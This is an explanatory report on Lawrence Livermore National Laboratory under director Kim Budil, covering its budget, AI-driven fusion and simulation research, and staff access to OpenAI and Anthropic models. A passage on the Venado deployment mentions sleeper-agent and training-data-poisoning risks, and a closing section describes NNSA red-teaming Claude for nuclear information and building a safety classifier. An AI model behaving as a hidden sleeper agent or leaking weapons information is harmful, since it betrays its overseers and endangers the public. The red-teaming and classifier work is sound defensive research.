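# Kim Budil and the AI leadership of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory

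## The laboratory, its director and the people who lead its AI work

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL, or Livermore) is a US government research laboratory in Livermore, California, and one of the country's three nuclear weapons laboratories, along with Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico. Kim Budil, a laser physicist, became its director in March 2021 and still held the post in June 2026, according to *Kim Budil*, an interview in Scientific American (Haelle, 2026). Under Budil, the laboratory has brought the supercomputer El Capitan into service and given its staff access to commercial AI models. Brian Spears, who used to lead the laboratory's AI strategy, is now technical director of the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy (DOE) programme to speed up research with AI.

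### What Livermore does and who runs it

Livermore's core mission is nuclear deterrence, or discouraging an attack by maintaining a credible ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Budil described Livermore as "a national security lab with a nuclear core" in *Kim Budil and Pamela Isom*, an episode of the podcast AI or Not. The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so its weapons scientists assess whether ageing warheads would still work by running computer simulations and checking them against experiments on materials, components and small amounts of fusion fuel. This work of keeping the weapons safe, secure and reliable is called stockpile stewardship. Livermore uses the same tools in its work on hypersonic flight, space, cyber security and defence against biological threats.

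The government owns the laboratory and a contractor runs it. The University of California founded Livermore in 1952 and managed it alone for 55 years. Lawrence Livermore National Security (LLNS) took over on 1 October 2007. According to The Washington Times' *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, LLNS's original partners were the university, the engineering firms Bechtel, Babcock and Wilcox and URS, and the research organisation Battelle. The customer is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for the nuclear stockpile.

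According to a web page that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had online in 2013, DOE determines the mission and pays for the work, the laboratory's employees decide how best to do the research, and LLNS provides the management. NNSA grades LLNS every year, and the grade affects how much the contractor earns. For its nuclear weapons work in fiscal year 2025, LLNS was rated "Excellent" and received 93% of the $20.4 million in fees at stake, according to the Department of Energy's *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026). In the same year, NNSA extended the LLNS contract without opening it to competition.

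Livermore has about 8,800 full-time employees, according to the laboratory's *Managing for the Future* (2026), a chapter of its annual report for 2025. About 70% of the staff have been there for ten years or less. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, funding from all sources was $3.71 billion and operating costs were $3.45 billion, according to the laboratory's *Lab at a Glance* (2025). The laboratory has grown quickly since 2022, when its official biography *Kimberly S. Budil* listed nearly 8,200 employees and an annual budget of about $2.8 billion.

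### Budil's route to the job

Budil planned to become a lawyer. She told the podcast that she chose physics as a first degree because some lawyers had said a technical background would be useful, and then found she preferred it. Her graduate work at the University of California, Davis, was part of a joint programme with Livermore, where she researched her dissertation on how single atoms behave in strong laser fields. She stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher and then joined the staff, moving from tabletop lasers to the laboratory's large ones.

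Budil's later jobs were closer to a director's work. She worked twice in Washington on assignment, including a period as senior adviser to DOE's under secretary for science, and she helped to set up a nuclear counterterrorism programme. She then became the University of California's vice president for national laboratories, in charge of the university's oversight of Livermore, Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley. In 2019 she returned to Livermore to lead the weapons programme, the first large part of the laboratory she had run.

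LLNS announced Kim Budil's appointment as director on 28 January 2021, and she started on 2 March, according to the American Nuclear Society notice *Kim Budil selected as director of Lawrence Livermore Lab* (2021). She succeeded Bill Goldstein and is the 13th director and the first woman in the post.

As the laboratory's director, Budil is also president of LLNS, the company whose fee depends on NNSA's opinion of the laboratory's performance.

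### What the director decides, and what Washington decides

The director's most distinctive duty is the annual assessment of the nuclear stockpile. In fiscal year 2025 Livermore completed the 30th cycle, in which its staff tested and analysed the weapons in its care: the B83 bomb, the W80-1 cruise missile warhead and the W87-0 warhead for land-based missiles. Livermore and Los Alamos then reviewed each other's weapons. Livermore's *Strategic Deterrence* (2026) describes this step as a formal and comprehensive peer review. The directors of Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia must then report to the president, through the secretaries of energy and defence, on whether the weapons are safe, secure and effective, and whether the country can stay confident in them without a nuclear test. Budil therefore has a direct part in one of the most sensitive questions in US nuclear policy, although the president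 would decide whether to resume testing.

Budil also sets the laboratory's strategy. According to the biography in the United States Energy Association's *Kim Budil*, the director has "broad delegated powers" over programmes and operations and is the laboratory's most senior contact with DOE, NNSA, the LLNS board and the University of California. Budil told the podcast that she might deal with sewers, electrical supply, new buildings, personnel problems and fusion experiments on the same day.

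Control over internal research money may be the most useful of these powers for AI. DOE lets its laboratories spend part of their funds on projects they choose themselves, through Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD). Across all the DOE laboratories, LDRD spent $1.01 billion on 2,648 projects in fiscal year 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Report on LDRD at the DOE National Laboratories* (2026). Budil said on the podcast that Livermore had used its internal money "for the last few years" to build up AI expertise, tools and relationships with AI companies. The laboratory therefore did not have to wait for a national AI programme. Its freedom is limited by DOE's duty to report each laboratory's LDRD spending to Congress every year.

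Budil describes her dealings with Congress as education, in which she explains to members what the laboratory does with public money. NNSA requests that money, and its head, Williams (2026), presented the agency's budget request to a House subcommittee in April 2026. Congress decides how much to provide. Much of the money is designated for specific work before it reaches the laboratory. The request for fiscal year 2027 has separate lines for individual warheads, such as $188.7 million for Livermore's work on the W87-1 and $68.1 million for the W80-4. A director can argue for a different balance and has a good deal of say in how the staff do the work, but does not choose which warheads the country builds.

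### How much of the budget goes to weapons

Budil told the podcast that "maybe two thirds of the lab, by budget" goes to the nuclear deterrence mission. Tri-Valley CAREs, a local watchdog group that opposes Livermore's weapons work, put the share at "nearly 90%" of the 2027 request in *Huge Increase for "Modernizing" Nuclear Weapons Production; Science Budget Slashed*. The group's figures work out to 89%.

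Both are right. The official figures are in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026) and in Livermore's summary of its funding.

| What the figure counts | Weapons money | Total | Weapons share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025, money from all sponsors | $2,384 million | $3,706 million | 64% |
| Fiscal 2025, DOE money only | $2,405 million | $2,815 million | 85% |
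| Fiscal 2026 as enacted, DOE money only | $2,295 million | $2,646 million | 87% |
| Fiscal 2027 request, DOE money only | $2,837 million | $3,204 million | 89% |

The two rows for 2025 explain nearly all of the disagreement. The weapons money is almost the same in both, and the totals differ by about $890 million. Budil's share is a share of everything Livermore receives, including payments from other government departments and outside partners. The DOE tables leave those out. Work for such sponsors cost about $470 million in fiscal year 2025, roughly half of the gap. Some of the remainder may come from accounting, since the tables also ignore balances carried over from earlier years. (Tri-Valley CAREs used a slightly earlier version, the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026), but its total is less than $1 million lower and the share is the same.)

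DOE's account for weapons money, Weapons Activities, is broad. Of the $2,837 million requested for Livermore in 2027, $579 million is for laser fusion and $233 million is for simulation and computing. About $620 million more would go to buildings, maintenance, security guards and information technology. Maintaining and modernising warheads, together with the production work that supports them, accounts for about $855 million, or 27% of all the DOE money in the request. The 89% share therefore covers much more than building bombs. It is still reasonable to count the fusion laser as weapons spending, since Budil said that Livermore did not build it to produce energy and that it serves national security missions.

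Civilian science is declining at Livermore, though Tri-Valley CAREs overstates the decline when it writes that the laboratory no longer pursues it. The 2027 request includes $38 million for Livermore from DOE's science budget, down from $56 million in 2025, and most of the reduction is in biological and environmental research. Weapons funding for Livermore would rise by 24% over 2026, less than the 35% increase that the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* gives for Weapons Activities nationwide.

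These are still only requests. In late November 2026, Congress had not passed a budget for fiscal year 2027, and the laboratories were funded at 2026 levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

### Brian Spears and the Genesis Mission

Spears has been the most prominent of Livermore's AI leaders. He led the laboratory's AI strategy and its AI Innovation Incubator (AI3), an office for joint research with companies and universities. Before that he was best known for leading modelling work behind the laboratory's first fusion ignition. His speaker's biography from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Brian Spears*, lists him as technical director of the Genesis Mission, a national post, and still a member of Livermore's technical staff. It describes the AI strategy job as a previous one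 and does not name a successor.

President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade, using AI, supercomputers and the scientific data of DOE's 17 national laboratories, as Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reported. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, directs the mission. In the summary of a talk at Oak Ridge, Spears gives a second aim, "innovation overmatch", by which he means responding to new challenges faster than US adversaries can. About 15 federal agencies have joined and committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised a further $2.5 billion, mostly as computing time and access to models.

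From the start, scientists worried about who would pay for Genesis. DOE's Office of Science is the largest US funder of the physical sciences, with about $8.2 billion a year. When DOE reorganised in late 2025, the science reporter Adrian Cho reported that some observers feared the office would shrink as AI grew. The White House's 2027 budget request supported that fear. According to a DOE summary table, it would cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, or 13%, and give $1.2 billion to a new office for AI and quantum computing. Gil would oversee both offices. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be part of a wider federal research effort, not a substitute for the rest of it.

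Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request. A Senate draft from November 2026 would instead allow about $468 million for work related to Genesis, spread over three DOE offices. In a November 2026 interview for Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was moving money out of other research in the meantime. The 2027 request cannot settle whether DOE is doing so, because it covers the White House's plans for future money, not transfers within the current budget. Gil told Wilkinson that Genesis is "limited by funding", and according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he wants Congress to provide more money for science and to write the programme into law.

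Livermore has less to lose in this dispute than most DOE laboratories. Only $51 million of its DOE money, about 2%, came from the science budget in 2026. Its AI work can also draw on weapons funding. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $115 million that Congress gave NNSA in 2025 specifically to speed up nuclear security missions with AI.

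## How Livermore uses AI in weapons and fusion research

Most of Livermore's AI research builds on physics simulation, so both run on the same supercomputers. The laboratory uses the largest, El Capitan, mainly for classified stockpile work. It uses a smaller companion system, Tuolumne, for unclassified research.

### El Capitan

El Capitan entered the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, in first place in November 2024. Its measured speed was 1.742 exaflops, or 1.742 billion billion calculations a second, according to TOP500's *No. 1 since November 2024*. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists a new measurement, taken a year later, of 1.809 exaflops. Budil called the machine number one on the podcast AI or Not. It lost that position in June 2026 to LineShine, a Chinese system in Shenzhen that reached 2.198 exaflops, just over a fifth faster. El Capitan was still second in November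 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

The ranking measures how fast a machine solves a large set of linear equations, so it is only a rough guide to how well the machine runs AI. The machine's processors are a better guide. El Capitan uses AMD's MI300A chips, which combine ordinary processor cores with a graphics processor (GPU), and Budil put the number of GPUs at 45,000. A GPU does many simple calculations at once. Physics codes use this to update millions of points in a simulated object, and neural networks use it to multiply large tables of numbers.

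One of the laboratory's fusion projects combines the two uses. In *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network with 100 million parameters in about an hour on only four MI300A chips. The training data came from about 3,000 physics simulations, each taking roughly five minutes. Running them one after another would take more than ten days, but a supercomputer can run them in parallel.

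Budil told the podcast that Livermore still lacks several things it needs for AI. DOE's experimental facilities produce data "by the truckload", but people must select and organise it before an AI model can learn from it. Classified work needs separate infrastructure and data stores on a secure network. Livermore is working with AMD on software to make full use of El Capitan, and Budil thought the laboratory probably needed more computing power too.

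### How cognitive simulation works

Livermore's best-documented use of AI is at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), where a giant laser's 192 beams heat the inside of a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder gives off X-rays that crush a tiny capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until their nuclei fuse. Researchers call it ignition when the fusion releases more energy than the laser delivered.

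Kelli Humbird, who leads NIF's cognitive simulation group, said in Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* that the facility can make only a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year. Simulations help researchers choose between designs, but they can take days and they simplify the physics. Cognitive simulation is Livermore's name for AI methods that combine simulations with experimental data. In the basic version, which Spears explained in an LLNL article (2024), researchers train a neural network to imitate the simulations, which gives them a fast substitute called a surrogate model. They then retrain part of the network on real experiments to correct for errors in the simulation code.

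For the NIF shot of 5 December 2022, the team used a more elaborate version. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, set out the steps:

1. The team ran about 30,000 simulations of a capsule imploding. They varied eight inputs, including the timing and symmetry of the X-rays and the amount of capsule material that mixes into the fuel.
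2. They trained a surrogate model on the results. The next step needs about a million calculations, far too many for the simulation code itself.
3. For each past shot, they used the surrogate to work out which inputs could have produced the measured neutron count, temperature and other results. This is a form of Bayesian inference, and it gives a range of plausible flaws for each shot instead of a single answer.
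4. They compared shots with the same design. NIF had repeated its record shot of August 2021 several times, with varying results, because the targets and laser pulses were never quite identical. From this the team estimated how much the flaws vary from shot to shot.
5. They adapted the surrogate to the new design. With perhaps two weeks to make a prediction, they could not run another 30,000 simulations, so they ran a few dozen at carefully chosen points and retrained the surrogate on those.
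6. They fed the range of flaws from step 4 into the retrained surrogate. This produced a spread of possible energy yields, and the share of them above the laser energy was the probability of ignition.

Real experiments therefore influenced this forecast through the estimated flaws, while the retraining used new simulations. The method assumes that a new design will suffer from much the same flaws as the old one. It also includes some human judgement. *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments*, the summary of a talk on the work, lists experts' prior beliefs among the factors that determine the stated uncertainty, along with measurement error, design changes and variation between shots.

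### The ignition forecast

A team under the physicist Annie Kritcher designed the December 2022 experiment using conventional simulations. NIF had raised its laser energy from 1.9 to 2.05 megajoules (MJ), and Kritcher's team chose a capsule with a thicker wall to use the extra energy. The cognitive simulation team then estimated how well this design would work under real conditions.

According to LLNL's account of the experiment, the team predicted a 50.2% chance of ignition, compared with 17.3% for the August 2021 design. The team showed its forecast to the laboratory's senior leaders a few days before the shot. It also projected a yield two to three times the 2021 record of 1.35 MJ. The shot produced 3.15 MJ, or 2.3 times the record.

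Livermore's researchers have since given other probabilities for the same shot. In November 2023, Kustowski and colleagues put it at 48%, compared with 7% for the 2021 design. In 2025, Spears, Humbird and colleagues published the work in *Science*, with a probability of 74%. Their analysis combined NIF data, detailed simulations and expert knowledge, and took more than 30 million hours of processor time. Humbird told Gizmodo that later changes to the physics in the model had raised its predictions from 50% to 70%. The 74% therefore seems to come from a revised model, and the 50.2% from before the shot is the figure to judge as a forecast.

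A single success is weak evidence that 50% was the right number, since either outcome would have been consistent with it. The yield was a harder test, and the forecast passed. Humbird said at the time that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model" and that the team wanted to repeat the exercise throughout 2023. Kustowski and colleagues reported that later shots with the 2.05 MJ design agreed with the predictions. This is better evidence than the first shot alone, though it comes from experiments similar to the one for which the team had adapted the model.

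The method may be most useful for choosing between designs before anyone builds them. Kustowski and colleagues compared three untested ones:

| Design | Forecast chance of ignition | Middle half of forecast yields |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 2.8 to 7.3 MJ |
| B | 93% | 6.0 to 9.9 MJ |
| C | 74% | 1.9 to 8.6 MJ |

Design B is the clear choice. Of the other two, C is more likely to produce a very high yield but also more likely to fail, and a designer who looked only at the best case could easily miss that risk.

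### How far fusion yields have risen

Gain is the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy delivered to the target. It was about 0.71 in August 2021 (1.35 ÷ 1.9) and 1.54 in December 2022 (3.15 ÷ 2.05). LLNL described the second result as a net energy gain of about 150%, which is misleading because the output was 154% of the input, so the net gain was 54%.

NIF has since gone well beyond this. Budil told AI or Not that the best yield was "over 8 megajoules for a gain of over 4". At the 2022 laser energy, a gain above 4 would require more than 8.2 MJ. Budil attributed the progress to better target designs, and it is unclear how much AI contributed.

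NIF is still not a power station. The calculation leaves out the electricity needed to run the laser, which is far more than the energy in the beams. Budil said practical fusion power would need much more efficient systems, materials that survive years of radiation, reactors that make their own tritium, and machines that run around the clock.

### AI agents for fusion design

Livermore's newer work uses AI agents, which are language models that can operate other software and decide what to do next. Shachar and colleagues built a group of them called the Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA) to design fusion capsules. A user describes a goal in plain English. A planning agent divides up the work, and others edit the simulation's input files, run jobs on the supercomputer, analyse the results and suggest the next design. The researchers gave each agent a limited set of tools because they found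 this more reliable than letting it write and run any code.

In the main demonstration, the agents used a surrogate model trained on about 3,000 simulations. The surrogate runs in about two microseconds, compared with around five minutes for the simulation code. In each of nine rounds, the agents tested 20 designs, analyzed graphs of the fuel's predicted temperature and density, and chose new values for the next round. The early designs varied widely and many fell short of the ignition threshold, but all 20 designs in the ninth round exceeded it.

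That is a good result for an automated design process, but the ignition was only simulated. Shachar and colleagues write that designing an experiment would also require calibrating against real data, estimating uncertainty, correcting for simulation errors and validating against measurements. A person can also find an igniting design with the same surrogate by adjusting sliders. The experiment therefore shows that agents can carry out the search, but it is weaker evidence that they can find designs people would miss.

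A second study, *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026), tested the system on a wider range of software. The team included researchers from Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. Two of the three test problems were instabilities that can ruin a fusion capsule. One develops when a shock wave crosses the boundary between two materials, and the other when a lighter fluid pushes against a heavier one. The third problem was a high-speed impact.

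The largest test was a campaign of 1,800 simulations on Tuolumne. The agents chose which values to try, submitted the jobs, studied intermediate results and changed their strategy in response. Human experts set the goals and limits, and could review results along the way and evaluate the proposed designs. The researchers also checked the agent that builds simulation geometry by comparing its shapes with ones made by people. They call some failures inevitable and recommend clear error messages so that the agent can correct itself.

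### Running computer jobs and inspecting parts

Much of the work in simulation is routine: installing programs, choosing settings, submitting jobs and finding out why they failed. In *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows* (2026), Livermore researchers Sochat and Milroy tested whether AI agents could take over some of it. The agents had to run a scaling study, which measures how a program performs as it gets more computers, on Amazon's cloud. They also had to translate job instructions from one scheduling system to another, and to design and run a complete biology workflow.

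The agents completed all three tasks, but somewhat inefficiently. They tended to check running jobs at fixed intervals, although they could have set the system to notify them of changes. On a large machine, the delays between checks could waste expensive computing time.

A similar study, *Agentic Orchestration of HPC Applications in Cloud* (2026), shows how small some of these tests still are. The researchers wanted 32 cloud computers but could get only five over a week. Their agents ran scaling studies of three scientific programs while people closely monitored each one for correctness. For one program, the agent methodically enlarged the problem until it ran out of memory. The researchers also learned to tell the agent to number its jobs, which avoided naming conflicts and left a record people could inspect.

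Livermore also uses AI for the much narrower job of inspecting parts 3D-printed by direct ink writing, in which a printer builds an object from thin filaments of material. A camera photographs every layer, and software traces the centre of each filament and measures its width, whatever its direction or curve. LLNL reports that the system measured printed features accurately in real time, including on a production-scale part too large for conventional CT scanning.

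As a next step, Budil told the podcast, Livermore was building feedback loops in which AI would control the printer, monitor the print and make corrections "on the fly". LLNL describes the inspection system as a foundation for doing this in future. So far it has demonstrated only the measurement, not the hoped-for savings in time and labour.

### What is public about weapons work

The laboratory publishes far less about AI in weapons design than about AI in fusion. It does describe Aires Tide, an NNSA demonstration of new ways to design flight test vehicles. Livermore is contributing AI to optimise the payload, along with modelling and simulation. Its partners are Los Alamos, Sandia and the Kansas City National Security Campus, so the project combines design, manufacturing and flight testing. The laboratory presents it as an early example of the Genesis Mission in practice, but its short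 public description gives no figures for time saved or performance gained.

DOE has been more open about its plans. It has published 26 challenges for Genesis, and seven of them concern nuclear weapons and national security. According to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, DOE wants to use AI to:

- combine sensor data, simulations and intelligence to detect and respond to nuclear or radiological attacks;
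- trace radioactive material from a weapon or an incident back to its source;
- search satellite images and other data for signs that nuclear material is being moved illicitly;
- analyse decades of records from weapons tests and experiments, including classified results, handwritten notes and film;
- schedule and steer weapons experiments that do not involve nuclear tests, and analyse their results as they come in;
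- plan safety and remove unnecessary procedures at hazardous production sites; and
- speed up the handover from the people who design nuclear weapons to the people who make them.

The archive project could help with the shortage of usable data that Budil described. The old records are also hard to replace without new explosive tests.

None of the seven challenges would let AI decide whether to launch a weapon. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, told Scientific American that nobody in government was proposing this. He was more worried that people would treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth", particularly when they assess a real or possible attack. That concern applies most directly to the first challenge, where a false alarm could be very dangerous. At NIF, a bad forecast wastes an experiment and researchers learn within hours how far off they were, whereas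 a warning system would have few real attacks to learn from.

Livermore's share of Genesis looks more civilian. According to LLNL, DOE selected Livermore researchers to lead 10 projects in the programme's first phase and contribute to 19 others. The 10 they lead cover supercomputing, fusion energy, Earth systems, materials, biology, quantum technologies and fundamental physics.

However, Bahrad Sokhansanj, a former Livermore researcher now at the Institute for Law and AI, told Scientific American that much of the science DOE wants to speed up has both civilian and military uses. Faster biological research, for example, could also make it easier to develop biological weapons. Sokhansanj suggested that DOE spend some of the Genesis money on countermeasures and on cybersecurity to protect the results.

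## How OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came into the laboratory

Livermore's researchers train their own surrogate models, but the laboratory has turned to AI companies for general-purpose language models. In 2025 its scientists gained access to OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, and all Livermore staff gained access to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for unclassified work. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

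### OpenAI's models on Venado

Los Alamos was the first weapons laboratory to work closely with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2024 the two announced a project on using AI safely in biology research, and in October Los Alamos published a report on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers.

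Livermore joined the discussions that autumn. On 30 October 2024, researchers from Livermore and Los Alamos visited OpenAI to talk about what reasoning models could do for science. OpenAI staff visited Livermore on 6 December to see the National Ignition Facility, according to a timeline in OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”*.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the national laboratories on 30 January 2025, ten days after Trump's inauguration, at a Washington meeting attended by members of Congress, representatives of the new administration and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* described the announcement as part of OpenAI's effort to work with that administration. In OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company said it would work with Microsoft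 to install o1 or a similar model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to share. Livermore's scientists therefore use these models on another laboratory's machine, not on El Capitan.

OpenAI listed six broad uses for its models:

- basic science;
- treating and preventing disease;
- cybersecurity and protecting the power grid;
- energy production and infrastructure;
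- detecting biological, cyber and other threats; and
- fundamental mathematics and physics.

OpenAI discussed nuclear security separately and described the work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. For this work it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. It did not say who would make the final decision if a laboratory and the company disagreed about a use.

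On 28 February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine national laboratories, including Livermore, spent a day trying out OpenAI's models on their own research problems. The organisers had planned for 1,000. Participants used models including o3-mini on subjects ranging from natural pesticides to nuclear forensics, which traces nuclear material to its source. OpenAI counted more than 4,000 research questions and 20,000 prompts, but did not report how often the answers were right or useful.

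Venado was at first an open research machine. When the agreement was announced, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said it would move the computer to a classified network, and it had done so by 28 August. By then Venado, which has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor and graphics chips, was running o3, a newer reasoning model. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), the planned work included studying how plutonium ages and ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats. Plutonium aging is a central problem in stockpile stewardship because the plutonium in American warheads is decades old.

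Los Alamos described plans for Venado rather than results, and gave no figures for how much Livermore's scientists use it. OpenAI has released much stronger models since then. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2026. This is an online service for agencies in general, so the release does not show that anyone has updated the model on Venado.

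### Claude for the whole staff

Anthropic's route into Livermore was more like an ordinary software purchase. It started with a pilot in March 2025, when about 3,200 scientists and operational staff tried Claude at an event called aiEDGE for Innovation Day. In July Anthropic announced that it was extending Claude for Enterprise, its product for large organisations, to the entire laboratory, which it put at about 10,000 people. It also listed the national laboratories' first "AI Jam" among the steps that led to the deployment. This appears to be the February event, although OpenAI's account of that day mentions only OpenAI's models.

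Anthropic said Livermore's teams were using Claude in fusion research, 3D printing, computational biology and software for supercomputers. Claude also helps the National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center analyse data for the response to nuclear, chemical or biological releases. Staff could give it hundreds of documents or a program of more than 100,000 lines in a single query. Much of the benefit was likely to come from more routine work, such as documentation.

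Anthropic's description makes the deployment sound closer to weapons work than it was. The company mentioned nuclear deterrence and collaboration "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects", but FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* reported that even some unclassified data would have to wait for a version with FedRAMP High approval. FedRAMP is the government's programme for checking the security of online services, and High is its level for the most sensitive unclassified data. The service Livermore was to use did not yet have that approval.

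### A classified machine and a commercial service

The two arrangements gave Livermore's staff different things:

| | OpenAI's o3 | Anthropic's Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Where it ran | Venado, at Los Alamos | Commercial online service |
| Who could use it | Researchers at three weapons laboratories | About 10,000 people at Livermore |
| Type of work | Classified national security research | Unclassified research and office work |
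| Examples | Plutonium ageing, biological threats | Data analysis, programming, documents |

Installing a model on a classified machine lets researchers use it with data that they could never send to a company's servers, but someone has to approve and install each new version. A commercial service is easier to update and to offer to thousands of people, though the supplier can also change or withdraw it.

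Isolation does not remove every security risk. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that giving AI models access to sensitive nuclear data creates a new risk that nuclear weapons will spread. The paper is mainly about companies that want to use AI to prepare licensing documents for nuclear plants, but some of its argument applies to Venado. A classified network makes it much harder for outsiders to reach the model or the data, but it does not fix flaws the model already had when it arrived. For example, someone may have planted misleading material in its training data, or it may be a "sleeper agent" that behaves normally until a particular trigger appears.

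Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that people tend to trust AI output too readily, and that checking convincing text for subtle errors can take longer than writing it. Some of their evidence, such as accuracy tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, is out of date. Better models make fewer mistakes, but this may make reviewers less careful. That is a serious concern in weapons work, where scientists cannot check their conclusions with an explosive test.

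### The order to stop using Anthropic's products

On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. The Pentagon had demanded use of Claude for every lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or to fire weapons without human involvement. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that the dispute came to a head over whether, in a hypothetical nuclear attack, the military could use Claude to shoot down a missile heading for the United States.

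Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a company from military supply chains. He said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic.

Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* named Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley among the places where the order could disrupt work. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Several other agencies gave more definite responses. The Office of Personnel Management stopped using Claude shortly after the order, and the Treasury moved about 100 programmers to OpenAI and Google products. According to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, DOE did not answer the publication's questions about its plans.

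Neither DOE nor Livermore appears to have said publicly whether the laboratory's staff still have Claude. The six months ran out in late August 2026, so they may well have lost it. But because a contractor runs Livermore, it was less clear how an order to federal agencies would apply there than in a government department, and the courts have disagreed about whether the government's actions were legal.

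Anthropic brought two cases against the government. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction in March 2026, finding that the government's measures were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She ruled against the government again in August. The second case, in Washington, concerns a separate law that lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers on national security grounds. A federal appeals court panel upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

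On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Even a final decision might not settle matters at Livermore, because the case is about what the Pentagon may exclude from its supply chain, and DOE could still choose to avoid Anthropic.

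### The nuclear classifier

The relationship between the government and AI companies goes beyond buying and selling software. NNSA knows which questions a person might ask when trying to build a nuclear weapon. An AI company cannot easily learn this on its own because much of it is secret.

NNSA began testing Claude in a top secret setting in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its staff spent about a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of the models, a method known as red teaming. They then helped Anthropic to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic described the process in August 2025:

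1. NNSA used its tests to draw up a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the contents with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that separates such conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, from examples that NNSA supplied. This meant that it did not have to show the government its users' conversations.
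4. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly. Anthropic made changes and repeated the test.

The classifier raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* noted.

The absence of false alarms is less impressive than it sounds. The three percentages are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. CDO Magazine (2025) reported 300 prompts, so only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier could make no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts and still have a false-alarm rate of 3% or more.

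This matters because dangerous conversations are rare in practice. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations about nuclear subjects are dangerous, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would catch about 95 of the 100 but also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations. A person or another system would then have to tell them apart.

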